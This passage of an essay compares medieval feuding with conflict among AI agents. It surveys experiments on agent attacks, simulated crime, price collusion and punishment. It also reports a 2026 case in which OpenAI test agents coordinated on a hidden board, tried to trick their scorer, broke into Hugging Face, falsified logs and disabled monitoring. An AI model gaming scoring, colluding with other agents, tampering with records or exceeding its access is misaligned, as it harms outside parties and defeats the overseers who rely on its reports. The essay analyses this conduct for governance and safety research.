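|---|---|---|---|---|
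| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

A third agent made war more likely, since each agent then had two others to worry about. Telling the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods made war certain. Even Sonnet, the most peaceful model, attacked in every such game. Many of the agents reasoned backward from the tenth period, when both sides should attack because there is no future peace left to protect. Knowing that, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on to the first.

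Public messages reduced the number of wars. One GPT-5 agent more or less reinvented the letter of defiance, proposing that anyone who wanted to attack should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". But persuasion can't explain most of the effect, because the gap appeared in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. Almost all the wars began in that period, in 51 of the 80 ordinary games and 33 of the 80 games with messages. Knowing that a rival would later see its message seems to have been enough to keep an agent from attacking.

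These war rates may also depend on how the agents interpret the prompt, which is unclear about whether payoffs add up over time. An agent that counts only a single period should always attack, because attacking is better whatever the other agent does. The first attack ends the game, so the experiment involves fear of a first strike but no retaliation or other punishment.

### Refusing crimes or punishing them

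Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of the Emergence World town to test the effects of law enforcement. Their town, CoordX World, had ten agents with the original profiles, but 39 tools instead of more than 120. Every agent used the same model, a version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step reasoning. They chose Grok as a worst case because the original Grok town had been violent. Their four studies comprise 79 runs, each lasting two or three simulated days.

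The three researchers had an interest in the outcome. Two of them designed CoordX, the record-keeping protocol they were testing, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting harder, but they also built the town in which the system succeeded.

Under the protocol, every action is a signed entry in a record that all parties hold. The town can prevent a crime with a rule that checks the entry and blocks the action before it takes effect. Or it can let the crime happen and use the record to prove who did it, which helps deter crime.

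The first study compared towns with no enforcement, towns with signed records that nobody used, and towns that blocked all four crimes (punching, intimidation, theft and arson). Agents committed about 12 crimes per run without enforcement and 9 with unused records. That difference means little, because individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. In the towns that blocked crimes, agents attempted 87 crimes and none succeeded. One of these three towns still collapsed when agents ran out of energy.

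Other towns allowed a limited number of each crime. None exceeded its limits, but in one town agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. So a ban has to cover substitutes as well as the most common crime.

In the second study, agents could profit from crime because a successful punch or threat earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's wages. The table shows total crimes over five runs of each kind and lists one agent, Anchor, separately from the other nine.

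| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 251 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Anchor's profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggestions of physical confrontation. With punishment, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes, as deterrence would predict, but Anchor committed so many more that total crime rose. Five runs are too few to be sure of either change. Punishment was also rare, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and made only 54 reports for 527 crimes.

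In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they filed about one report for every three crimes. Towns that used the shared record upheld 36 of 39 reports (92%), while towns that relied on witnesses upheld 21 of 50 (42%). Much of this gap came from the study's design, because the program decided each case in the witness towns by a random draw. The odds were based on how often police in New South Wales start legal action over such crimes, from 49% for intimidation down to 7% for arson. The comparison can show how agents behave when proof is certain, but not whether signed records work better than the testimony of real AI witnesses.

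There were fewer offenses when proof was certain, 118 against 154, and the total was lower in four of the five pairs of runs. Anchor's offenses fell only from 126 to 107, while the others' fell from 28 to 11. The prompt also told agents that a reported crime would always be proven, so deterrence by the warning may have mattered as much as the proof itself.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the punished agent typically offended again on its next turn. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agents that received them, but the expected penalties were too small to deter even an offender who weighed them against the gains. They estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was only about 69 points even if every report was proven. Agents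 would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor either, because in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

Offenders in the third study also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues call retribution. This resembles the counter-punishment in human experiments, but Anchor attacked so often that some of these crimes would probably have happened without the reports.

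### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, an honest program checked every action and judged every report, so an ordinary central log would have worked just as well as the CoordX protocol. The fourth study dropped the guarantee of an honest program and divided the agents among three organizations. In some runs, the organization that owned Anchor also hosted the town. In the others, there was no host, and an action took effect only if every organization other than the agent's own approved it.

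| Who checked actions | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None made |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All organizations, all honest | 0 | None made |
| All organizations, one cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence. It also filed false reports against random agents of the other two organizations, then found them guilty. It upheld none of the 42 complaints agents filed. Protecting Anchor didn't help the host's own side much, since 39 of Anchor's 71 crimes were against agents of the same organization.

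The researchers scripted the cheating, and they acknowledge that these results follow from the design. But they couldn't predict how the victims would react. The other organizations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organization. The researchers had expected the victims to stop complaining or to strike back. However, the victims repeatedly read in their prompt that the town refused crimes and that reported crimes were proven, and they had only two days to learn otherwise.

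Mutual checking is a good answer to an enforcer like Archbishop Aimon at Bourges, but it also gives every organization a veto. The cheating organization never used its veto to block its rivals' lawful actions, no two organizations conspired against the third, and the agents had no way to attack the record itself, but a real opponent might try all three.

### Punishment among equals

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same language model played 15 rounds of the public goods game. Before each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not, as people did in the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the table compares some of them with the people in the original experiment.

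| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, often because they calculate that free riding earns them more. This fits o1-mini, which contributed next to nothing in 69% of its decisions. The exception is o3-mini at medium effort, which always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode, although it contributed only about half its tokens. Two of the five reasoning setups ran only once, so the evidence for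 the general claim is weaker than the title suggests.

The agents also sustained cooperation differently from people. Every model gave out more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o cooperated fairly well without punishing at all. So the experiment shows that some models cooperate, but it is a weak test of deterrence. It also reshuffled the agents' identities every round, so none could pursue a vendetta.

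*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested punishment more directly, using the same game as Herrmann and colleagues. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, which are small by current standards, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Punishment raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In Teo's experiment, it lowered AI agents' final contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens. At three of those sizes, the agents mostly punished others that had contributed a lot. Agents using the largest model punished low contributors instead, as most people do, but their contributions still fell slightly.

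Teo also found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and infers that the agents were not retaliating. But the prompt for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in the current round. It doesn't mention earlier punishments, and it includes an assurance that punishers will stay anonymous. An agent that doesn't know it was punished can't take revenge, so the result is very weak evidence about whether language models are vengeful. The missing information might also explain why punishment didn't raise contributions, since agents had no reason to change in response to penalties they didn't know about.

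### Fines and price wars

Penalties worked much better in a simulated market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run two firms and decide how much of each of two goods to produce. The firms could compete in both goods, or each could leave one mostly to the other, which keeps prices high for customers. The two firms used either the same model or different ones, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all inexpensive models from 2025.

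The first of three setups had no rules against dividing the market. In the second, the prompt forbade it, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round. A firm could also face suspension. Every prompt included the firm's current status and advice on how to return to good standing.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules, 44.4% of those with a stated rule and 5.6% of those with enforced penalties. Enforced penalties reduced average collusion for every model and every pair. The stated rule had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the rule than without it. Kings who kept reissuing the same ban on feuding faced a similar problem.

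Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework, and the program that issued fines monitored much the same signs of market division that they later used to measure collusion. Agents might have learned to avoid those signs while still holding back from competition, a risk the researchers recognize. Fines, warnings and advice also arrived together, so the advice may explain part of the effect. Despite these limits, this is the best evidence here that penalties can change what AI agents do. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents were caught often.

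A cartel is a kind of private peace, because its members keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether AI agents carry out that threat. They copied a running market, made one firm in the copy cut its price, and compared its rival's reaction with what the rival did in the original. Their main agents ran on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which they trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn more. The agents learned different behavior depending on whom they trained against.

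| Rival in training | Prices the agent learned to charge | Its response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | About the competitive level | None |
| A rival that copied its last price | About the monopoly level | None |
| A rival that kept undercutting it | About the monopoly level | Matched the cut, in the best runs |

The agents in the second row kept prices high because losing money in training had deterred them from undercutting, but they never punished anyone. When paired with copies of themselves, they could earn the same profits as the agents in the third row, so nobody could tell the two kinds apart by their prices. Even the agents in the third row punished reliably in only four of nine training runs.

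No agent learned to start a price war against a cheating rival, although it would have been profitable, because agents hardly ever tried one. When Tran and Yu forced agents to fight price wars during training, the agents learned to fight them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in the situations where they had been forced to. Of nine pricing agents that had only a prompt and no such training, only one, running on GPT-5.2, punished cheating rivals. Most of those that wrote about price wars never fought one.

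An agent with a peaceful record may be keeping the peace to avoid retaliation, or it may be following a fixed habit regardless of what its rivals do. The best way for testers to find out which is to provoke it.

### Why the results conflict

The studies by Akkil and colleagues and by Chupilkin show how often agents attack when there is no enforcement. The other studies test some form of enforcement, but under very different conditions.

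| Experiment | Does the agent learn of its punishment? | What does it lose? | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, refused actions | It doesn't need to | Only the attempt | Prevention |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, sanctions | Yes | Influence, which its profile may not value | Deterrence |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes, for five rounds, but not from whom | Tokens | Deterrence, though agents seldom punished |
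| Teo | Apparently not | Tokens | Deterrence, weakly |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Yes, in every prompt | Profit, its stated goal | Deterrence |
| Tran and Yu | Yes, from past prices | Profit, its stated goal | Deterrence by rivals |

Memory probably explains part of the disagreement. A knight remembered a burned barn for the rest of his life, but a past penalty can affect a language model that just follows a prompt only if the prompt mentions it. The firms in the market study received a reminder of past penalties every round, while Teo's agents apparently received none.

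What the agent has to lose matters at least as much. A fine takes away the profit that a pricing agent is prompted to pursue, whereas Anchor was prompted to pursue conflict, and a sanction gave it more conflict. An AI agent's prompt largely determines which penalties deter it. The owner writes the prompt, so an owner may be able to make an agent ignore fines by adding a sentence.

Training can have a deeper effect on how agents respond to punishment. Tran and Yu's agents became wary of price cuts because they lost money thousands of times, and they stayed wary in later markets. Most of the other agents started each run with no experience of punishment. A company could therefore try to train agents to respect penalties, but Tran and Yu's results suggest that the agents would mainly learn to respect the kinds of penalties they met in training.

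Models differ even under the same conditions. In Chupilkin's basic game, Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 nearly always did. Anchor's profile was also used in the mixed town of Emergence World, where the agent ran on Gemini and committed only 3 of the 237 crimes. That count leaves out intimidation, which made up most of the crime in CoordX World, and crime wasn't profitable in the original town. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that a quarrelsome profile doesn't make every model violent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which the outcome of a turf war depended strongly on the generation of Claude. Some agents agreed to settle it by a performance tournament. The winner had chosen measures that favored itself, and the losers stood down.

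Prevention has the clearer results, partly because so little could go wrong. A program that refuses to run the "punch" command stops any model from punching, regardless of its goals or memory. Prevention also did better in a marketplace simulation of 18 agents that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

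But someone has to list the harmful actions in advance, and agents can do many kinds of harm through ordinary actions. Blocking listed actions would not have stopped the Claude agents from lying about their credits, because they lied just by talking. Refusing actions may also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed 4 of 39 tools, all four for committing crimes, and did not measure how this affected honest agents.

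Deterrence is still needed for harms that nobody can block in advance, but the evidence for it is too mixed to rely on. A better test would give the same model two profiles, one seeking profit and one seeking conflict, and set the expected fine well above the gain from crime. If both agents stopped offending, Anchor's record would look like the result of a penalty that was too low. If only the profit-seeker stopped, it would make more sense to punish whoever writes an agent's goals than the agent itself.

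## Enforcing rules on AI agents in use

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI hadn't told them to attack anyone outside the test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

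OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some had received impossible hacking tasks by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many aimed to trick the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

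METR, an independent AI evaluator, looked at 533 agents that were already using the board regularly when the attack began and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. These agents recognized that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assignment, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

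Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. KQED reports that it did so days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

All the attackers belonged to one company, so the case is only indirect evidence about disputes between agents with different owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats conflict as a risk even when every agent does what its owner wants, because the owners may want incompatible things. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that serve different users across the open internet with no shared norms and no way to resolve disputes. Competing firms' software can also collude, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the arrival of pricing algorithms in Germany's gasoline market in 2017 as real-world evidence.

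### Whom the authorities pursued

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of people's losses. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000, but the court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled.

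The state's other demands could matter more. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

Other governments are still gathering information. A coalition of states had already blamed what the Iowa Attorney General called OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued a subpoena, announced in Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In October the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).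 The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) describes this as part of a consumer protection inquiry. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude attacked three organizations during tests.

The European Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the act covers such escapes. If it doesn't, companies could face less liability for their experimental agents than for the ones they sell. OpenAI says the model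 mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype it never meant to release.

All these cases rely on holding superiors liable, as Scottish kings did when they made landowners answer for their men. It's too early to say whether this will work. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fear of liability may have contributed, but so may embarrassment or a sincere wish to fix the problem.

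### What each mechanism would need

The seven mechanisms that could have made private violence stop paying would act on different parties if people used them on AI agents.

| Mechanism | Acts mainly on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Agent | A lasting identity and something the agent can lose |
| Usable courts | Owner | The right to sue, reliable evidence and quick decisions |
| Superior force | Agent | Control over something the agent can't work without, and limits on whoever has that control |
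| Liability of superiors | Owner or developer | A way to trace the agent, and an owner with enough money |
| Loss of the reputational reward | Both | Records that survive a change of name |
| Gains from trade | Both | Contracts that each side expects the other to keep |
| Learned self-restraint | Agent | Training that still works in unfamiliar situations |

### Penalties and disposable agents

A knight had one body and one family name, whereas an owner can copy an agent, delete it or restart it under a new name. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, a new agent with the same task arrived, and the first agent gave it a file of research. Deleting the first agent after that would have achieved very little, because the new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents.

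Restarting an agent can also erase its memory of an offense. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to trigger a reset that would have wiped their recent records and returned their memory to an earlier state. Any agent punished afterwards would not have known what it had done.

Many of the agents thought the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They cheated anyway, but this belief led them to look for ways to falsify the record. When agents thought they were already disqualified, others pressed them to run risky experiments because they had no score left to lose. Outlaws under the imperial ban were in a similar position.

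A penalty has to take away something that affects what the agent can do next. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), agents almost stopped giving each other energy when they were allowed to keep running after their own ran out. Fines in points that buy nothing should therefore have little effect. But even a fine in real money may fail, because developers can't be sure what an agent is trying to achieve. Hadfield and Koh compare training an agent to writing a contract, because no one can specify everything in advance in either case.

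### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, much as the internet relies on common protocols such as HTTPS. These systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and remedy harm. If every agent had to show a valid identity before using a payment system, an owner couldn't escape a debt by starting a new copy of the agent.

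One objection to universal identification is that it would let companies and governments follow everything people do through their agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a narrower method, in which an authority places distinctive text, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it. The company that supplies the model can then search its records for that text and identify the customer using the agent. This doesn't require every agent to register in advance or keep revealing its identity.

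Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests on real agents whose operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who do try to hide, the proposal uses canaries that keep their meaning when paraphrased, so that filtering them out also damages the agent's work. This is a promising way to investigate an attack without monitoring everyone. However, it needs a supplier that keeps records and cooperates, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer has no such supplier.

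Responsibility can also be unclear after the owner is found. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it wrote the test, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. In ordinary use, one company may train the model, a second may build the agent, and a customer may give it instructions. It seems fairest to hold each liable for what it controlled, but each would then have a reason to blame the others, and the victim might have to sue all three. Making one of them pay first and recover the money from the others would be simpler for victims.

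### Evidence that agents can alter

Courts can settle disputes between firms without treating agents as people, because the owners can already sue. Evidence is a bigger problem. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% managed to falsify them. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. A log is therefore much stronger evidence if the other party also keeps a copy, as in the CoordX experiments.

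The owner may also control the evidence. OpenAI gave METR and its partner, Redwood Research, more than a thousand transcripts and six days at its offices. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text. One LessWrong reader replied that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

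Voluntary access works best with the companies that least need supervision, and even subpoenas may not be enough. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

Reputation also depends on good records, and on discouraging owners from replacing an agent that has a bad record with a new one. Suppose a marketplace scores agents from 0 to 1, and each new job counts for a tenth of the score. An agent with a perfect score that cheats on one job falls only to 0.9. If new agents start at 0.5, it can cheat seven times before its owner would gain by replacing it. Starting new agents near zero would solve this but would make it hard for honest ones to find work. A deposit that the owner loses if the agent cheats is probably better.

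### Automatic enforcement without a sovereign

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) try to avoid relying on one powerful enforcer by dividing the work of government. Agents from different owners debate and vote on rules for their shared tasks. They write the rules as smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that carry out their own terms. Ordinary software then does the work within those limits. Humans judge disputes, and each agent's human owner receives the rewards and sanctions.

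Some enforcement happens even if the humans do nothing. The system freezes work that looks suspicious, and agents that perform badly gradually lose reputation and receive fewer tasks. Agents can't rewrite the basic rules or change how the system evaluates them. The system also checks each proposed rule before it takes effect, so an agent can't pass a forbidden rule and accept the penalty later.

Ruan and Zhang have a good reason for letting agents write the detailed rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. This may not apply to AI agents, because part of the human effect may come from pride or a sense of fairness.

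AgentCity still has something like a sovereign. Its founders write the basic rules, and humans can change them later. The system also supplies the official agents that register members, run debates and turn decisions into code. Participants have to trust these agents, and Ruan and Zhang leave elections for these roles to future work. The design also assumes that most owners are reasonable. If a group of dishonest owners could easily create thousands of agents, it might take over the voting, so the system needs a reliable way to identify the person behind each agent.

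The blockchain can record which programs worked together, but not what happened inside them. It also can't stop an agent from attacking a company that never joined. Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's test, so better rules for the participants would have protected it only if those rules had also kept the agents from escaping the test.

Superior force can work against AI agents, since Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off access. But OpenAI reports that agents later compromised more of its own infrastructure, and in October it also disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Enforcement is weak if agents can reach the systems used to control them, so the enforcer should run its controls on separate systems. Someone other than the agents' owner should be able to inspect those controls.

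### Rights that make peace pay

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property and make enforceable contracts. Without these rights, such a system could lose everything whenever humans chose to shut it down or retrain it, so it would have a reason to attack first. Humans who understood this would have a reason to strike even earlier. Contracts would let both sides gain from many small exchanges, which an attack would end.

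The proposal would also give an AI system something to lose, which would make fines more useful. However, an agent that owns money can also pay for computers, helpers or an attack. A human owner might try to avoid liability by having an agent with little money sign risky contracts, leaving victims with a claim against an empty account. The law could deal with this by keeping owners liable alongside their agents.

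A deeper objection is that trade protects people only while they have something to offer. A system that could do everything more cheaply without people might gain more from taking their property than from buying their services. Even mutual dependence doesn't guarantee peace, since German nobles feuded with the neighbors and relatives they depended on. The case for these rights is therefore strongest for systems that have lasting goals but still need people. It doesn't obviously apply to an agent that exists for an hour to book a flight.

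Trade between agents also needs credible commitments. Hadfield and Koh discuss how agents, unlike humans, could read each other's source code before they deal. Suppose each of two agents follows the rule "cooperate if the other's program is identical to mine, and otherwise cheat." Neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other would detect the change. Cooperation can therefore be stable even if they meet only once.

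In practice, nobody can predict what a large language model will do by reading its billions of parameters. An agent could also show one program and run another. It's more realistic to have a simple, readable program hold the money and release it when both sides have delivered, since the agents then don't need to understand each other.

### Training agents to hold back

Self-restraint would be the best mechanism if it were reliable, because a restrained agent needs no judge or guard. Developers can try to train it into a model, and if they succeed, every copy has it from the start. But copies of a model also share its flaws, so they may all fail in the same situation, whereas one duelist in a regiment could lose his temper while the others stayed calm.

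The agents at Hugging Face recognized that the attack was wrong and mostly joined it anyway, so training a model to identify bad behavior isn't enough. Testers also have to see what the model does when cheating looks useful and other agents are already cheating. California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models. If so, agents may have the least self-restraint during the tests that require them to hack.

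Training can also have unintended effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Training a model to show restraint in one kind of task might likewise make it more restrained in others, but developers can't yet count on this.

### A dispute over a payment

Suppose a supplier's agent claims 100 from a customer for processing data, and the customer's agent refuses to pay. The supplier's agent has enough access to disable the customer's online ordering system. Doing so would get the supplier paid eight times in ten, but would cost it 10 in lost business and the customer 300 in lost sales. With no penalty, the supplier would gain an average of 80 − 10 = 70.

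If the supplier's claim is valid, a lawsuit costs 40 and recovers the money six times in ten, so suing is worth 20 on average. If the claim is false, a lawsuit would succeed only one time in ten, so the supplier would do better to drop it. In both cases, the supplier makes more money by disabling the system.

Now suppose the supplier is liable for the customer's loss of 300 if the customer can prove who caused it. The two firms can also use a fast arbitrator, which is right 95% of the time, charges each side 2 and holds the disputed money until it decides. The last column shows how likely proof must be for the supplier to prefer the peaceful option.

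| Peaceful option | Supplier's claim | Value of the peaceful option | Chance of proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow court | Good | 20 | 17% |
| Slow court | False | 0 | 23% |
| Fast arbitrator | Good | 93 | None |
| Fast arbitrator | False | 3 | 22% |

The arbitrator removes an honest supplier's reason to attack, even without liability. It has almost no effect on a dishonest supplier, which must still be deterred by the threat of having to pay. That threat is weak if the supplier is a shell company with assets of only 40, because the supplier would then gain from pressing a false claim even if the customer were certain to prove what had happened.

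Liability also affects the agent only if the agent considers its owner's losses. An agent told only to collect the money compares an 80% chance of success by force with a 60% chance in court, and ignores the 300 its owner would lose. The owner therefore has to restrain the agent beforehand, and a careless owner may not.

Some owners might even prefer an aggressive agent. If the customer believes that the supplier's agent will disable the system regardless of the consequences, paying 100 is cheaper than losing 300, even if the supplier's claim is false. But if the customer also sets its agent never to give in, the two firms lose more than 300 in a dispute over 100. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose an agent's goals could start a race to the bottom.

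Prior refusal avoids these problems. If the company that hosts the ordering system blocks every outside command to shut it down unless the customer or the arbitrator approves, the supplier's agent can't carry out the threat, regardless of its goals or its owner's wealth.

But refusal has the same weakness as a ban on feuding. If the supplier can turn only to a slow court, refusal helps a customer who doesn't want to pay a genuine debt. If defending a lawsuit costs the customer 30, withholding the money costs 60 + 30 = 90 on average, less than paying the 100. With the arbitrator, withholding costs 97, and a late fee of 5 would raise that to about 102. The host should therefore block the harmful command and make sure the supplier has somewhere to take its claim.

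A complete block could be dangerous, because the supplier might have to disconnect the customer's system at once if it were spreading malicious software. One solution is to allow an emergency shutdown that ends after a few minutes unless the arbitrator confirms it. The supplier should still pay for a false alarm, and the host should pay if it blocks a justified shutdown or sells its approval.
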